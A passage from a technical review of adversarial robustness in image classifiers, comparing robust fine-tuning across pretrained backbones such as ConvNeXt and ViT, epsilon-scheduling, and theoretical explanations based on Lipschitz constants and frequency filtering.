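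The advantage also varies with the task. Without the penalties, AdvFLYP beats TeCoA 44.4% to 35.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.5% to 11.8% on cars. TeCoA leads 60.0% to 56.0% on pets, many of which belong to breeds in ImageNet, and 13.1% to 4.7% on satellite images. On ImageNet, PMG-AFT beats the full version of AdvFLYP 39.4% to 31.2% under PGD, as expected, since PMG-AFT was fine-tuned on that dataset. On four altered versions of ImageNet, with changes such as sketches and unusual poses, AdvFLYP leads by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

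### When robust pretraining pays

A robust backbone helps most when fine-tuning alone would build little robustness, as with small datasets. When Hua and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned all the weights of a ViT-B, starting from a robust model instead of a standard one added 10.8 points on Caltech-256, which has 15,000 training images, but only 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. A robust backbone should also help more when training is short. Five epochs were enough for Hendrycks and colleagues, but would have been far too few from random weights.

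The same change of starting model also helps when fine-tuning updates few weights. On CIFAR-10, it added 8.6 points to the ViT-B with LoRA, 22.9 with visual prompts and 35.6 with linear probing. A robust backbone is close to a requirement for an engineer who can't retrain the whole network.

For fine-tuning to preserve the robustness gained in pretraining, the new images should resemble the pretraining images, at least if most of the backbone stays frozen, and the attack should be no stronger than the one used in pretraining. Under an attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the same limit used to pretrain the robust Swin, linear probing on Stanford Dogs scored 73.5% and adapters 68.5%. At 8/255, linear probing fell to 30.9% and adapters to 36.3%. Adapters did better at this limit because they had learned some resistance to the stronger attack during fine-tuning, while the frozen features used in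 linear probing had not.

Fine-tuning nearly always has to be adversarial to preserve robustness. The one exception here is linear probing on images similar to the pretraining data, where ordinary fine-tuning preserved most of the robustness. With a large dataset and enough compute to train every weight adversarially, a robust backbone may add only a point or two, and a better standard backbone could help more.

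## Robust fine-tuning compared across forty pretrained models

Most studies of robust fine-tuning compare too few backbones to show whether a result holds for other architectures or kinds of pretraining. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares forty and claims that convolutional networks pretrained with labels often do best. Its tables give a score for every combination, so readers can compare pairs of models that differ in only one respect. Those pairs support the narrower claim that ConvNeXt does well after almost any kind of pretraining and plain ViTs do poorly after most, but that the value of extra data and of robust pretraining varies by architecture.

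### Backbones, protocols and scores

The forty backbones cover 19 architectures and have 5 million to 90 million parameters. Twenty-six had standard supervised pretraining, six of them in several stages, such as ImageNet-22k followed by ImageNet-1k. Five had robust pretraining, four had image-only self-supervised pretraining, and three were CLIP models. The other two, which the paper calls "fusion" models, were CLIP models trained further on ImageNet labels.

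The researchers fine-tuned each backbone with classic adversarial training and with TRADES, under three protocols: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. They made the training perturbations with ten steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically, at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

The six datasets show everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite views of land use, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. The study trained 1,440 models and measured the accuracy of each under five conditions: unperturbed images, common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, and AutoAttack under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. This gave 7,200 accuracies in total.

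Two scores summarise the results for each combination of backbone and loss. The sum score adds up its accuracies over the 30 pairs of dataset and test condition, so dividing by 30 gives a mean accuracy. The Borda score uses only ranks:

B(i) = Σᵥ (mᵥ − rankᵥ(i))

Here v runs over the same 30 pairs, rankᵥ(i) is combination i's rank among the 80 tested under the same protocol, and mᵥ is the number of distinct ranks, which is 80 unless there are ties. The highest possible Borda score is therefore 2,370.

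Two of the five conditions averaged in the mean accuracy involve no attack, so a model that classified every clean and corrupted image correctly but no attacked image would score 40%. A mean above 40% requires some robust accuracy, while a mean of 20% or 30% shows that the model did badly even on ordinary images, had no resistance to attack, or both.

### ConvNeXt and plain ViTs after 50 epochs

These are selected results for 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES. The Borda places are out of all 80 combinations, including those with classic adversarial training.

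| Backbone | Type | Pretraining | Mean accuracy | Borda place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k labels | 66.0% | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | CLIP on LAION-2B | 64.7% | 4 |
| CoAtNet-2 | Hybrid | ImageNet-12k labels | 62.9% | 3 |
| CoAtNet-2 | Hybrid | ImageNet-12k, then 1k labels | 62.5% | 2 |
| Swin-B | Attention-based | ImageNet-22k, then 1k labels | 60.2% | 8 |
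| EVA-02-B | Attention-based | Masked-image modelling on ImageNet-22k | 58.7% | 6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k, then 1k labels | 56.7% | 5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | Robust, ImageNet-1k labels | 55.4% | 9 |
| CoaT-T | Hybrid | ImageNet-1k labels | 52.8% | 18 |
| ViT-B | Attention-based | CLIP on LAION-2B | 42.8% | 30 |
| ViT-B | Attention-based | ImageNet-1k labels | 41.7% | 35 |
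| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | ImageNet-1k labels | 29.6% | 65 |

The winning ConvNeXt-B had a sum score of 19.79 out of 30 and ranked about fourth on average across the 30 pairs. A convolutional model was also the best on each of the six datasets. On the datasets of everyday objects and land use, the best model's accuracy was above 80% under all five conditions.

The paper reports that large convolutional and hybrid models beat large attention-based ones on average. But all seven large convolutional backbones are versions of ConvNeXt-B, and eight of the ten large attention-based ones are versions of ViT-B. With TRADES, the seven ConvNeXt-Bs average 58% and the eight ViT-Bs 35%. The other two attention-based models, Swin-B and EVA-02-B, average 59%, so the low attention-based average is largely due to plain ViTs. Convolution doesn't guarantee a good result, since ResNet-50 does worse than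 most of the small models.

The closest comparison of convolution and attention at this size is between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B models trained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k. Swin-B has the higher mean accuracy, 60.2% to 56.7% with TRADES and 55.9% to 50.4% with classic adversarial training, while ConvNeXt-B has a slightly higher Borda score with both losses. The ConvNeXt-B that ranks first was pretrained on ImageNet-22k alone, and the benchmark includes no Swin-B with that pretraining. At the smaller size, ConvNeXt-T clearly beats Swin-T, 52.0% to 33.3% with TRADES, when both are pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

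Among models of 5 million to 10 million parameters, hybrids scored highest. CoaT-T and EdgeNeXt-S averaged 52.8% and 48.9% with TRADES, more than most versions of ViT-B, which has roughly ten times as many parameters. The paper lists EdgeNeXt as convolutional in some tables and as hybrid in others. MobileViT-S, also a hybrid, averaged only 18.8%.

The paper also describes hybrids as more uniformly robust, because their rankings under the five test conditions agree most closely. The average correlation between conditions is 0.87 for hybrids, 0.82 for attention-based models and 0.74 for convolutional ones. A high correlation means that models that do well under one condition tend to do well under the others, but a group can have a high correlation even if all its models perform poorly. A few badly trained models in a small group would also raise the correlation, because they score poorly under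 every condition.

### Pairs that differ in pretraining

The benchmark contains seven versions of ConvNeXt-B and eight of ViT-B, so it can also show how much pretraining matters when the architecture stays the same. With TRADES, mean accuracy ranges from 48.8% to 66.0% for ConvNeXt-B and from 17.8% to 50.8% for ViT-B, and the least accurate ConvNeXt-B beats seven of the eight ViT-Bs.

Pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a larger labelled dataset, instead of ImageNet-1k raised ConvNeXt-B's score from 54.7% to 66.0% but lowered ViT-B's from 41.7% to 30.7%. Adding a final training stage on ImageNet-1k then lowered ConvNeXt-B's score by nine points and ViT-B's by five. ConvNeXt-T, by contrast, scored highest with both datasets, at 55.0%, compared with 52.0% with ImageNet-1k alone and 50.2% with ImageNet-22k alone. It is hard to see why a larger dataset would help one backbone and hurt another, so some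 of these differences may come from how well each fine-tuning run was tuned.

The results for CLIP also depend on the architecture. CLIP pretraining on LAION-2B gave ConvNeXt-B a mean accuracy of 64.7%, 1.3 points below the best model, but gave ViT-B 42.8%, about the same as pretraining on ImageNet-1k labels. Hua and colleagues had judged CLIP a poor starting point for robust fine-tuning after testing it with a ViT-B. Further training on ImageNet labels, which produces the "fusion" models, raised the CLIP ViT-B to 50.8% but lowered the CLIP ConvNeXt-B to 48.8%. ViT-B therefore has the higher mean accuracy among the fusion models, the reverse of the usual order.

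The benchmark includes image-only self-supervision only for attention-based models, so it doesn't test how well this pretraining works with ConvNeXt. Among ViT-B models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the one trained with labels scored 41.7%, compared with 36.4% for MAE and 17.8% for DINO. Pretraining with labels also did best under classic adversarial training. EVA-02-B did well without labels, but it differs from these ViTs in architecture and amount of pretraining data.

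Five architectures have both a standard and a robust backbone trained on ImageNet-1k with labels. These are their mean accuracies after 50 epochs:

| Backbone | TRADES, standard | TRADES, robust | Classic, standard | Classic, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 55.4% | 48.0% | 45.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% | 49.0% | 47.3% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 32.8% | 26.3% | 39.3% |
| DeiT-S | 22.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% | 37.2% |
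| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.9% | 37.7% | 25.8% |

Robust pretraining helped in five of the ten comparisons. Averaged over the architectures, it added about two points with TRADES and subtracted about one with classic adversarial training. The winning ConvNeXt-B scored 10.5 points higher than the robustly pretrained one, but the latter was pretrained on less than a tenth as many images. When both kinds of pretraining use only ImageNet-1k, their results are almost equal. The benchmark has no robust backbone pretrained on a larger dataset, so it doesn't test whether standard pretraining would still do better if both used the same larger dataset.

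Singh and colleagues trained four of the five robust backbones, in versions with two different stems. The benchmark lists the backbones only by architecture, so the two models in a pair may differ in stem as well as pretraining.

The paper also suggests that robust pretraining brings limited returns in larger models. Going from medium to large backbones raised the average score by 12% for robust pretraining and 43% for supervised pretraining. But the robust group contains three medium models and two large ones, including the weak ViT-B. ConvNeXt is the only architecture with robust pretraining in both sizes, and its mean accuracy with TRADES rose from 49.0% for the medium model to 55.4% for the large one, about twice the gain of its standard counterpart.

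### Five epochs and linear probing

With less training, robust backbones took the top three Borda places:

| Protocol | Borda place | Robust backbone and loss | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 1 | ConvNeXt-T, TRADES | 20.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 2 | ResNet-50, classic | 22.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 3 | ConvNeXt-T, classic | 25.8% |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 1 | DeiT-S, classic | 30.4% |
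| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 2 | DeiT-S, TRADES | 23.2% |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 3 | ConvNeXt-T, TRADES | 25.2% |

A robust backbone still has the highest mean accuracy under both protocols, but its lead is smaller. After five epochs, a standard Swin-B with TRADES is second at 24.2%. In linear probing, EVA-02-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, all with standard pretraining, follow DeiT-S with 26% to 27%.

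The Borda score becomes unreliable when most models fail. In linear probing, EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES ranks tenth out of 80 by Borda score but 77th by sum score. Its mean accuracy is 1.8%, the same as random guessing would give on these six datasets. The model probably assigns the same label to every image. If so, a perturbation can't change its predictions, so it keeps its accuracy of about 1% under attack and outranks models that fall to zero.

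*A Guide to Robust Generalization* states that the best 50-epoch score, 19.79, is 61% higher than the best 5-epoch score, 7.73. The increase is 156%, and the paper appears to have given the percentage by which the 5-epoch score is lower.

Five epochs is very little training on datasets this small. The stated batch size is 1,042 images, slightly more than the whole flowers training set, so the weights would change once per epoch, or five times in total. On cars, the largest dataset, they would change about 35 times. A robust backbone has a clear advantage because it has less to learn. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned for five epochs, but on the 50,000 images of CIFAR.

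Some low scores under these protocols seem to come more from poor tuning than from poor features. The robust ConvNeXt-B averaged 11% in linear probing with TRADES, less than half the average of the smaller robust ConvNeXt-T. Hua and colleagues had found that linear probing from a robust backbone worked well on everyday objects.

The researchers recommend linear probing with TRADES as a low-compute way to shortlist backbones, because its sum scores tracked those of the 50-epoch protocol better than the scores from five epochs of full fine-tuning did. Linear probing favors robust backbones, so the shortlist would have to allow for that.

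### TRADES and classic adversarial training

TRADES did better overall than classic adversarial training, and its advantage grew with model size. Mean accuracy across the seven ConvNeXt-Bs was 58% with TRADES and 47% with classic adversarial training. Across the eight ViT-Bs, it was 35% and 28%. CoaT-T reached 52.8% with TRADES and 20.1% with classic adversarial training, a difference so large that the classic run may have failed.

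The researchers set β to 1 for every TRADES run because classic adversarial training has no comparable setting to tune. A higher β would probably have traded some clean accuracy for robust accuracy, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. Clean and corrupted images make up two of the benchmark's five test conditions, so clean accuracy counts heavily in its scores. A benchmark that counted only attacked images, or tuned β, might rank the losses and the backbones differently.

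The paper also reports that robust backbones benefit from a change of loss between pretraining and fine-tuning. On five of the six datasets, the best model with a robust backbone used a different loss in fine-tuning than in pretraining. All the robust backbones were pretrained with classic adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES, which also did better with most standard backbones. The evidence is weaker than the stated p-value of 0.041 suggests. If both losses were equally good, even a loss chosen in advance would have a 7/64 (about 0.11) probability of winning on at least five of the six datasets.

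### Tuning, attack strength and repeated runs

Each combination had 140 minutes on one GPU for its hyperparameter search, which covered learning rates, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. A model with 90 million parameters gets fewer trials in that time than one with 5 million. This makes the success of the large models more convincing, but the limit may have hurt architectures that are sensitive to these settings. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B are about the same size, so they should have had a similar number of trials, but ViT-B could still have ended up further from its best result if it needs more careful tuning.

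The robust accuracies may be higher than a standard AutoAttack test would give. The paper's appendix describes an iterator that moves through the available perturbations from one test image to the next, which suggests that each image was tested against only one of the four attacks rather than all four. If so, an image tested against a weak attack could count as robust even if another attack would have succeeded. The effect may also vary between models, because the four attacks don't rank all models in the same order.

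Each test set has at most 1,000 images, and the one for land use has 420. Sampling error in a mean over all six datasets is at most about 0.7 points, so small test sets can't explain gaps of ten or twenty points. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. The paper mentions no repeated runs, so readers can't tell whether training the same model again would change its mean from 30% to 40%.

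### Why fixed-strength adversarial fine-tuning can fail

Many of the weak scores may have a common cause. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that a standard backbone can fail to learn a new task at all when every training image is perturbed at full strength. They call the resulting loss of clean accuracy "suboptimal transfer". Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the loss reached 14% even at 1/255 and was at least 10% at 4/255. On the hardest tasks, clean accuracy ended below 5%.

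In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In robust fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation limit of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Training lasted 50 epochs, so a model that began to improve this late had little time left. Across datasets and perturbation sizes, the length of the delay and the final loss of accuracy had a correlation above 0.9.

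Ngnawé and colleagues propose ε-scheduling, which lets the model learn the task before it has to resist attacks. If ε* is the target limit, the limit used in epoch t is:

- 0, for t < T₁
- ε* · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁), for T₁ ≤ t < T₂
- ε*, for t ≥ T₂

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the model trains on clean images for about the first quarter of the 50 epochs, on gradually stronger perturbations for the next half, and on full-strength perturbations for the last quarter. Debenedetti and colleagues had also raised ε gradually when adversarially training models from random weights, but without the clean stage.

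The gradual increase is essential. When Swin-B trained on clean images of cars for 12 epochs and then switched directly to 4/255, its accuracy fell to 1.9% and never recovered. A steady increase from the first epoch to the last worked nearly as well as the full schedule. Changing T₁ and T₂ from their chosen values to 5 and 25 raised robust accuracy on this task from 43.2% to 48.6% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

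The comparison of the schedule with a fixed limit used six of the benchmark's standard backbones and classic adversarial training. The table shows averages over five datasets (aircraft, cars, birds, dogs and Caltech-256) for a limit of 4/255, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step APGD.

| Backbone | Clean, fixed ε | Clean, schedule | Robust, fixed ε | Robust, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
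| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 24.1% | 80.7% | 14.4% | 49.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k then 1k | 61.1% | 84.1% | 37.6% | 45.7% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-22k then 1k | 56.4% | 79.8% | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 12.7% | 73.8% | 5.7% | 39.1% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | 37.3% | 71.0% | 16.9% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 37.3% | 67.8% | 17.0% | 20.1% |

The schedule raised average clean and robust accuracy for every backbone and changed their ranking. The CLIP models moved from the last two places to first and fourth. Hua and colleagues had measured 5.3% robust accuracy for a CLIP ViT-B on Caltech-256 at 8/255. The schedule raised a CLIP ViT-B from 7.3% to 33.7% on the same test, so the earlier low accuracy had come more from the fine-tuning method than from the CLIP features.

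Under the schedule, ConvNeXt still beat the attention-based Swin-B by six points and CLIP ViT-B by ten. ConvNeXt-B also beat Swin-B with a fixed limit in this study, but Swin-B had the higher mean accuracy in the benchmark. The studies differ in datasets, tuning and test conditions, and a five-point gap between ConvNeXt and Swin does not seem to hold across such differences.

On tasks that a model could already learn, the schedule sometimes raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. At 4/255, the fixed limit gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, all on Caltech-256, birds or dogs. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore also report "expected robustness", the accuracy averaged over all perturbation sizes from zero to ε*. The schedule improved expected robustness in every combination. This measure suits applications where perturbations of all sizes are equally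 likely. Robust accuracy at the full limit matters more for security, because an attacker would normally use the largest perturbation allowed.

Ten-step APGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, but the difference was small where the researchers checked it. For the scheduled Swin-B at 4/255, switching from APGD to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 32.0% to 31.4% on aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on cars.

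Better tuning might have improved the fixed-limit results. The researchers spent 30 minutes tuning the settings for each backbone to maximise clean accuracy, then reused those settings for the schedule. In the benchmark, which used a longer search, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B averaged 51% over the five test conditions after classic adversarial training at the same fixed limit. The datasets only partly overlap, but this suggests that better tuning can prevent some of the failures without a schedule. The paper also gives two sets of results for Swin-B on cars at a fixed 8/255, with clean accuracies of 13.2% and 6.5%. If these are separate runs, random variation can double a score when training is close to failing.

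### Robust backbones compared with ε-scheduling

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned four robust backbones, this time from a different group's collection. Robust backbones trained well with a fixed limit and were much harder to attack than standard backbones trained with the schedule. The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255:

| Backbone | Aircraft, standard, schedule | Aircraft, robust, fixed ε | Cars, standard, schedule | Cars, robust, fixed ε |
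|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 38.0% | 62.0% | 57.7% | 68.4% |
| Swin-B | 32.0% | 56.5% | 43.2% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B | 13.2% | 43.3% | 19.1% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.1% | 41.8% | 19.3% | 45.8% |

The robust ConvNeXt-B nearly matched the standard one in clean accuracy on aircraft (78.3% against 78.4%), even though it was pretrained only on ImageNet-1k and the standard one was also pretrained on ImageNet-22k. CLIP pretraining came closest to making up for the lack of adversarial examples. The CLIP ConvNeXt-B with the schedule reached 50.7% on aircraft and 74.1% on cars, where no robust backbone scored as high.

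The 30-point gain for ViT-B from robust pretraining is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, where robust pretraining made almost no difference on average and lowered ViT-B's score by about 11 points. The benchmark's mean includes clean and corrupted images and two other norms, which would dilute a large gain under ℓ∞ but couldn't alone turn it into a loss. The two studies used different robust checkpoints and hyperparameter searches, and a weaker checkpoint or a badly tuned run could explain the benchmark's result. The benchmark's finding that standard pretraining matches or beats robust pretraining is therefore less secure than its finding that ConvNeXt does well. The studies share several authors and many backbones, so neither independently replicates the other, even where they agree.

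Robust backbones usually ended up less robust with the schedule than without it. On aircraft, the schedule lowered the robust ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7% and added only two points of clean accuracy, because the first 12 epochs on clean images undid some of the robust pretraining.

### The same ranking without attacks

ConvNeXt also led in a comparison without adversarial training. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023) tested pretrained backbones on classification, object detection, segmentation, image retrieval and unfamiliar kinds of images, in more than 1,500 training runs. It expressed each result as the number of standard deviations above or below the average backbone. Overall, ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k with labels came first, SwinV2-B second and a CLIP ViT-B third.

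The top of this ranking closely resembles the one for robust fine-tuning, so part of ConvNeXt's advantage there probably comes from features that transfer well to any new task. The exception is CLIP ViT-B, which ranked third here but 30th in the robust benchmark. Its large improvement under ε-scheduling suggests that its features were already good enough and that full-strength adversarial fine-tuning kept the model from using them.

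Goldblum and colleagues trace the lead of supervised pretraining to data volume. Supervised backbones were available with ImageNet-21k pretraining, while most self-supervised ones had seen only ImageNet-1k. They averaged the three best backbones in each group:

| Task | Self-supervised or CLIP | Labels, ImageNet-1k | Labels, ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
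| Image retrieval | 0.49 | −0.08 | 0.71 |
| Object detection | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| Segmentation | 0.31 | 0.72 | 1.07 |

When the pretraining datasets were similar in size, self-supervised pretraining was slightly better than supervised pretraining for classification and clearly better for retrieval, while supervised pretraining was still better for detection and segmentation. The robust benchmark has the same imbalance in pretraining data, but among its ViT-Bs pretrained on ImageNet-1k, supervised pretraining did better than MAE or DINO.

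Goldblum and colleagues did run one attack, 20-step PGD on ImageNet, against models that had only ordinary fine-tuning. Beside the robust benchmark's results for ViT-B, it shows how little such a test says about a backbone's value for robust fine-tuning:

| ViT-B pretraining | Ordinary fine-tuning, PGD at 1/255 | Robust fine-tuning with TRADES, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, ImageNet-1k | 53.6% | 17.8% |
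| MAE, ImageNet-1k | 50.9% | 36.4% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 47.9% | 42.8% |
| Labels, ImageNet-1k | 27.1% | 41.7% |

The two orders are nearly opposite. The PGD figures also seem too high. A supervised ResNet-50 kept 28.8% accuracy at 1/255 in this test but less than 1% in the tests by Benz and colleagues and by Çağatan and colleagues, so the attack probably missed many successful perturbations. In the results of Goldblum and colleagues, ViTs are more vulnerable than convolutional networks only when pretrained with labels, although they conclude this about ViTs in general. At 2/255, the most robust model was a ViT-B pretrained with MoCo v3, at 39.5%, ahead of the best ConvNeXt-B at 37.2%.

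## Theoretical and mechanistic explanations of the differences

Researchers have proposed causes for many of these differences, mostly after seeing the results they wanted to explain. An explanation can fit known results and still be wrong. The strongest test is to change only the proposed cause and check whether robustness changes as predicted.

### Model size and the law of robustness

Larger models usually end up more robust after adversarial training. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem that may help to explain why. It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

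|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If a score has to move by m before the label changes, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below m/L can change the label, so a small L guarantees some robustness.

Suppose that a model with p parameters trains on n examples of d values each. With high probability, every such model that fits the training labels more closely than their noise level has

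L ≥ c · √(nd/p)

The value of c depends on how closely the model fits the noise, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to memorise n labels, but memorising them smoothly takes about nd parameters.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some randomness, that a small change in the weights changes the model's output only a little, and that the data satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that the output of any smooth function stays close to its average for nearly all inputs. It holds for Gaussian data, for points spread evenly over a sphere and for some curved surfaces, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. The proof has four steps:

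1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and give the inputs random labels of +1 and −1. To fit them, the function must output both values often, but isoperimetry makes at least one of them rare, with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. For n independent examples, the chance that this function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. At finite precision, p parameters can describe about eᵖ different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
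4. This chance is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke take n, the number of images, as 14 million and d, the number of pixel values per image, as about 200,000, so nd is 2.8 × 10¹². They guess that the effective dimension of natural images, the number of directions in which they vary, is about a hundred times smaller than d. A smooth model would then need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust networks of the time. They call this reasoning highly speculative. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, fewer than ViT-H has.

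Their check on MNIST is also rough. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law gives 1 million to 10 million parameters, depending on the effective dimension.

The largest robust models fit the law less well. ViT-g/14 trained on more than a billion images, so with an effective dimension of 2,000, nd would be over 2,000 times its parameter count, yet it was the most robust ImageNet model in the large-scale studies. The theorem may not apply to it, because a network that sees each image only a few times may never fit the noise in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level would avoid their conclusion.

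The law can't rank architectures, because it depends on how many parameters a model has and hardly at all on how the model uses them. With the ImageNet figures above and an effective dimension of 2,000, √(nd/p) is 17.9 for ViT-B and 17.7 for ConvNeXt-B. A convolution reuses each weight across the image, but that weight counts only once in p. The law also gives only a lower bound, so two models of equal size can both satisfy it even if one has a Lipschitz constant a thousand times larger.

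Peng et al. and Gowal et al. found that deep, narrow networks were somewhat more robust, but Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gives this finding little support. For a network with D layers, their bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favour such networks, but they show that the factor D almost disappears if the layers' weights stay moderate in size.

Later papers have relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the data, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, such as a classifier's class scores. Experiments that vary model size, like those of Bartoldson and colleagues, test the prediction that size helps robustness, but they measure robust accuracy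 on new images, whereas the theorem links the Lipschitz constant to the fit on training images.

### Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A convolutional network has a finite Lipschitz constant, no larger than the product of its layers' constants. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

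The case where each patch is a single number xᵢ shows why. The output for patch i is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, where the weights Pᵢⱼ come from a softmax over a·xᵢxⱼ and a is a learned constant. If xᵢ = 0, all N weights equal 1/N and the output is the plain average. Its rate of change with respect to xᵢ is

1/N + a · Var(x₁, …, x_N)

The variance has no upper limit, so the rate of change has none either. For three patches with values 0, t and −t, and a = 1, the rate is 1 when t = 1 and 67 when t = 10. When the other two patches lie far apart, a slight change to the first quickly shifts the attention weights towards one of them.

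The proof needs inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it does not show that transformers are easier to attack. Kim and colleagues note that self-attention is Lipschitz on a bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) says this restriction is not a significant limitation in practice. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the Lipschitz constant grows with the number of patches and the size of the inputs, so it can still be large.

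A finite bound on how much a convolutional network can amplify an input change doesn't make it robust. If each of fifty layers can at most double a change, the bound for the whole network is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has a finite bound and still fails on every image when attacked at 4/255. Robustness depends on how quickly the output changes near real images, and the experiments show no general disadvantage for attention there.

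Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that does have a Lipschitz constant. It computes the weights from the distance between queries and keys instead of their dot product, and uses the same matrix to produce both. They tried it on character-level language modelling, measuring likelihood and training stability. Training image models with each version of attention and attacking them would test the explanation directly.

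### Attention and convolution as frequency filters

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies make up edges, texture and most noise. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, argue that attention is a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies, while convolution is a high-pass filter. Attention smooths because it takes a weighted average with positive weights, whereas a convolution can have negative weights and so can amplify the difference between neighbouring pixels.

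Park and Kim measured the frequencies in a network's features after each layer. In a ViT, attention layers nearly always reduced high frequencies, except in the early layers, where they increased them. The fully connected layers between the attention layers increased high frequencies. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) presents a proof that attention blocks can act only as low-pass filters, even with several heads and skip connections, but the early attention layers that Park and Kim measured don't follow this pattern.

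If the account is right, fine perturbations should harm convolutional networks most and coarse ones should harm transformers most. Park and Kim found this with random noise, which says little about an optimised attack. The filtered PGD perturbations of Shao and colleagues are a closer test. They kept either the lowest 32×32 of an image's 224×224 frequency components or the highest 192×192. These are accuracies at ε = 0.01:

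| Model | No attack | Coarse part only | Fine part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-B/16 fed by a ResNet | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| T2T-ViT-24, which merges neighbouring patches first | 82.2% | 77.7% | 8.2% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |

The prediction holds for fine perturbations but not clearly for coarse ones, which lower ResNeXt-50's score by almost as many points as ViT-B/16's. MLP-Mixer's low score under fine perturbations suggests that patches alone, without attention, don't explain ViT's resistance to them. However, the test is indirect because it filters finished perturbations, which shows only which frequencies the attack used. An attacker confined to one frequency band would search within it for the worst perturbation.

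The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attack the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels. Each attack searches for a change that raises the classification loss while keeping the ℓ2 distance from the original image small. They compared the attacks at equal image quality.

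Attacks that changed pixels worked best against ResNets, while attacks that changed phase worked best against ViTs and Swin-B. When the distortion was large enough for most attacks to succeed, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in phase or magnitude. This pattern disappeared when the average change was below about 1/255. The phase attack on ViT-B mostly altered low frequencies. Restricting the attack to the highest frequencies made it much weaker against ViT-B but stronger against ResNet-50. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) similarly reports that convolutional networks are more vulnerable to changes in middle and high frequencies, and transformers to changes in low and middle ones.

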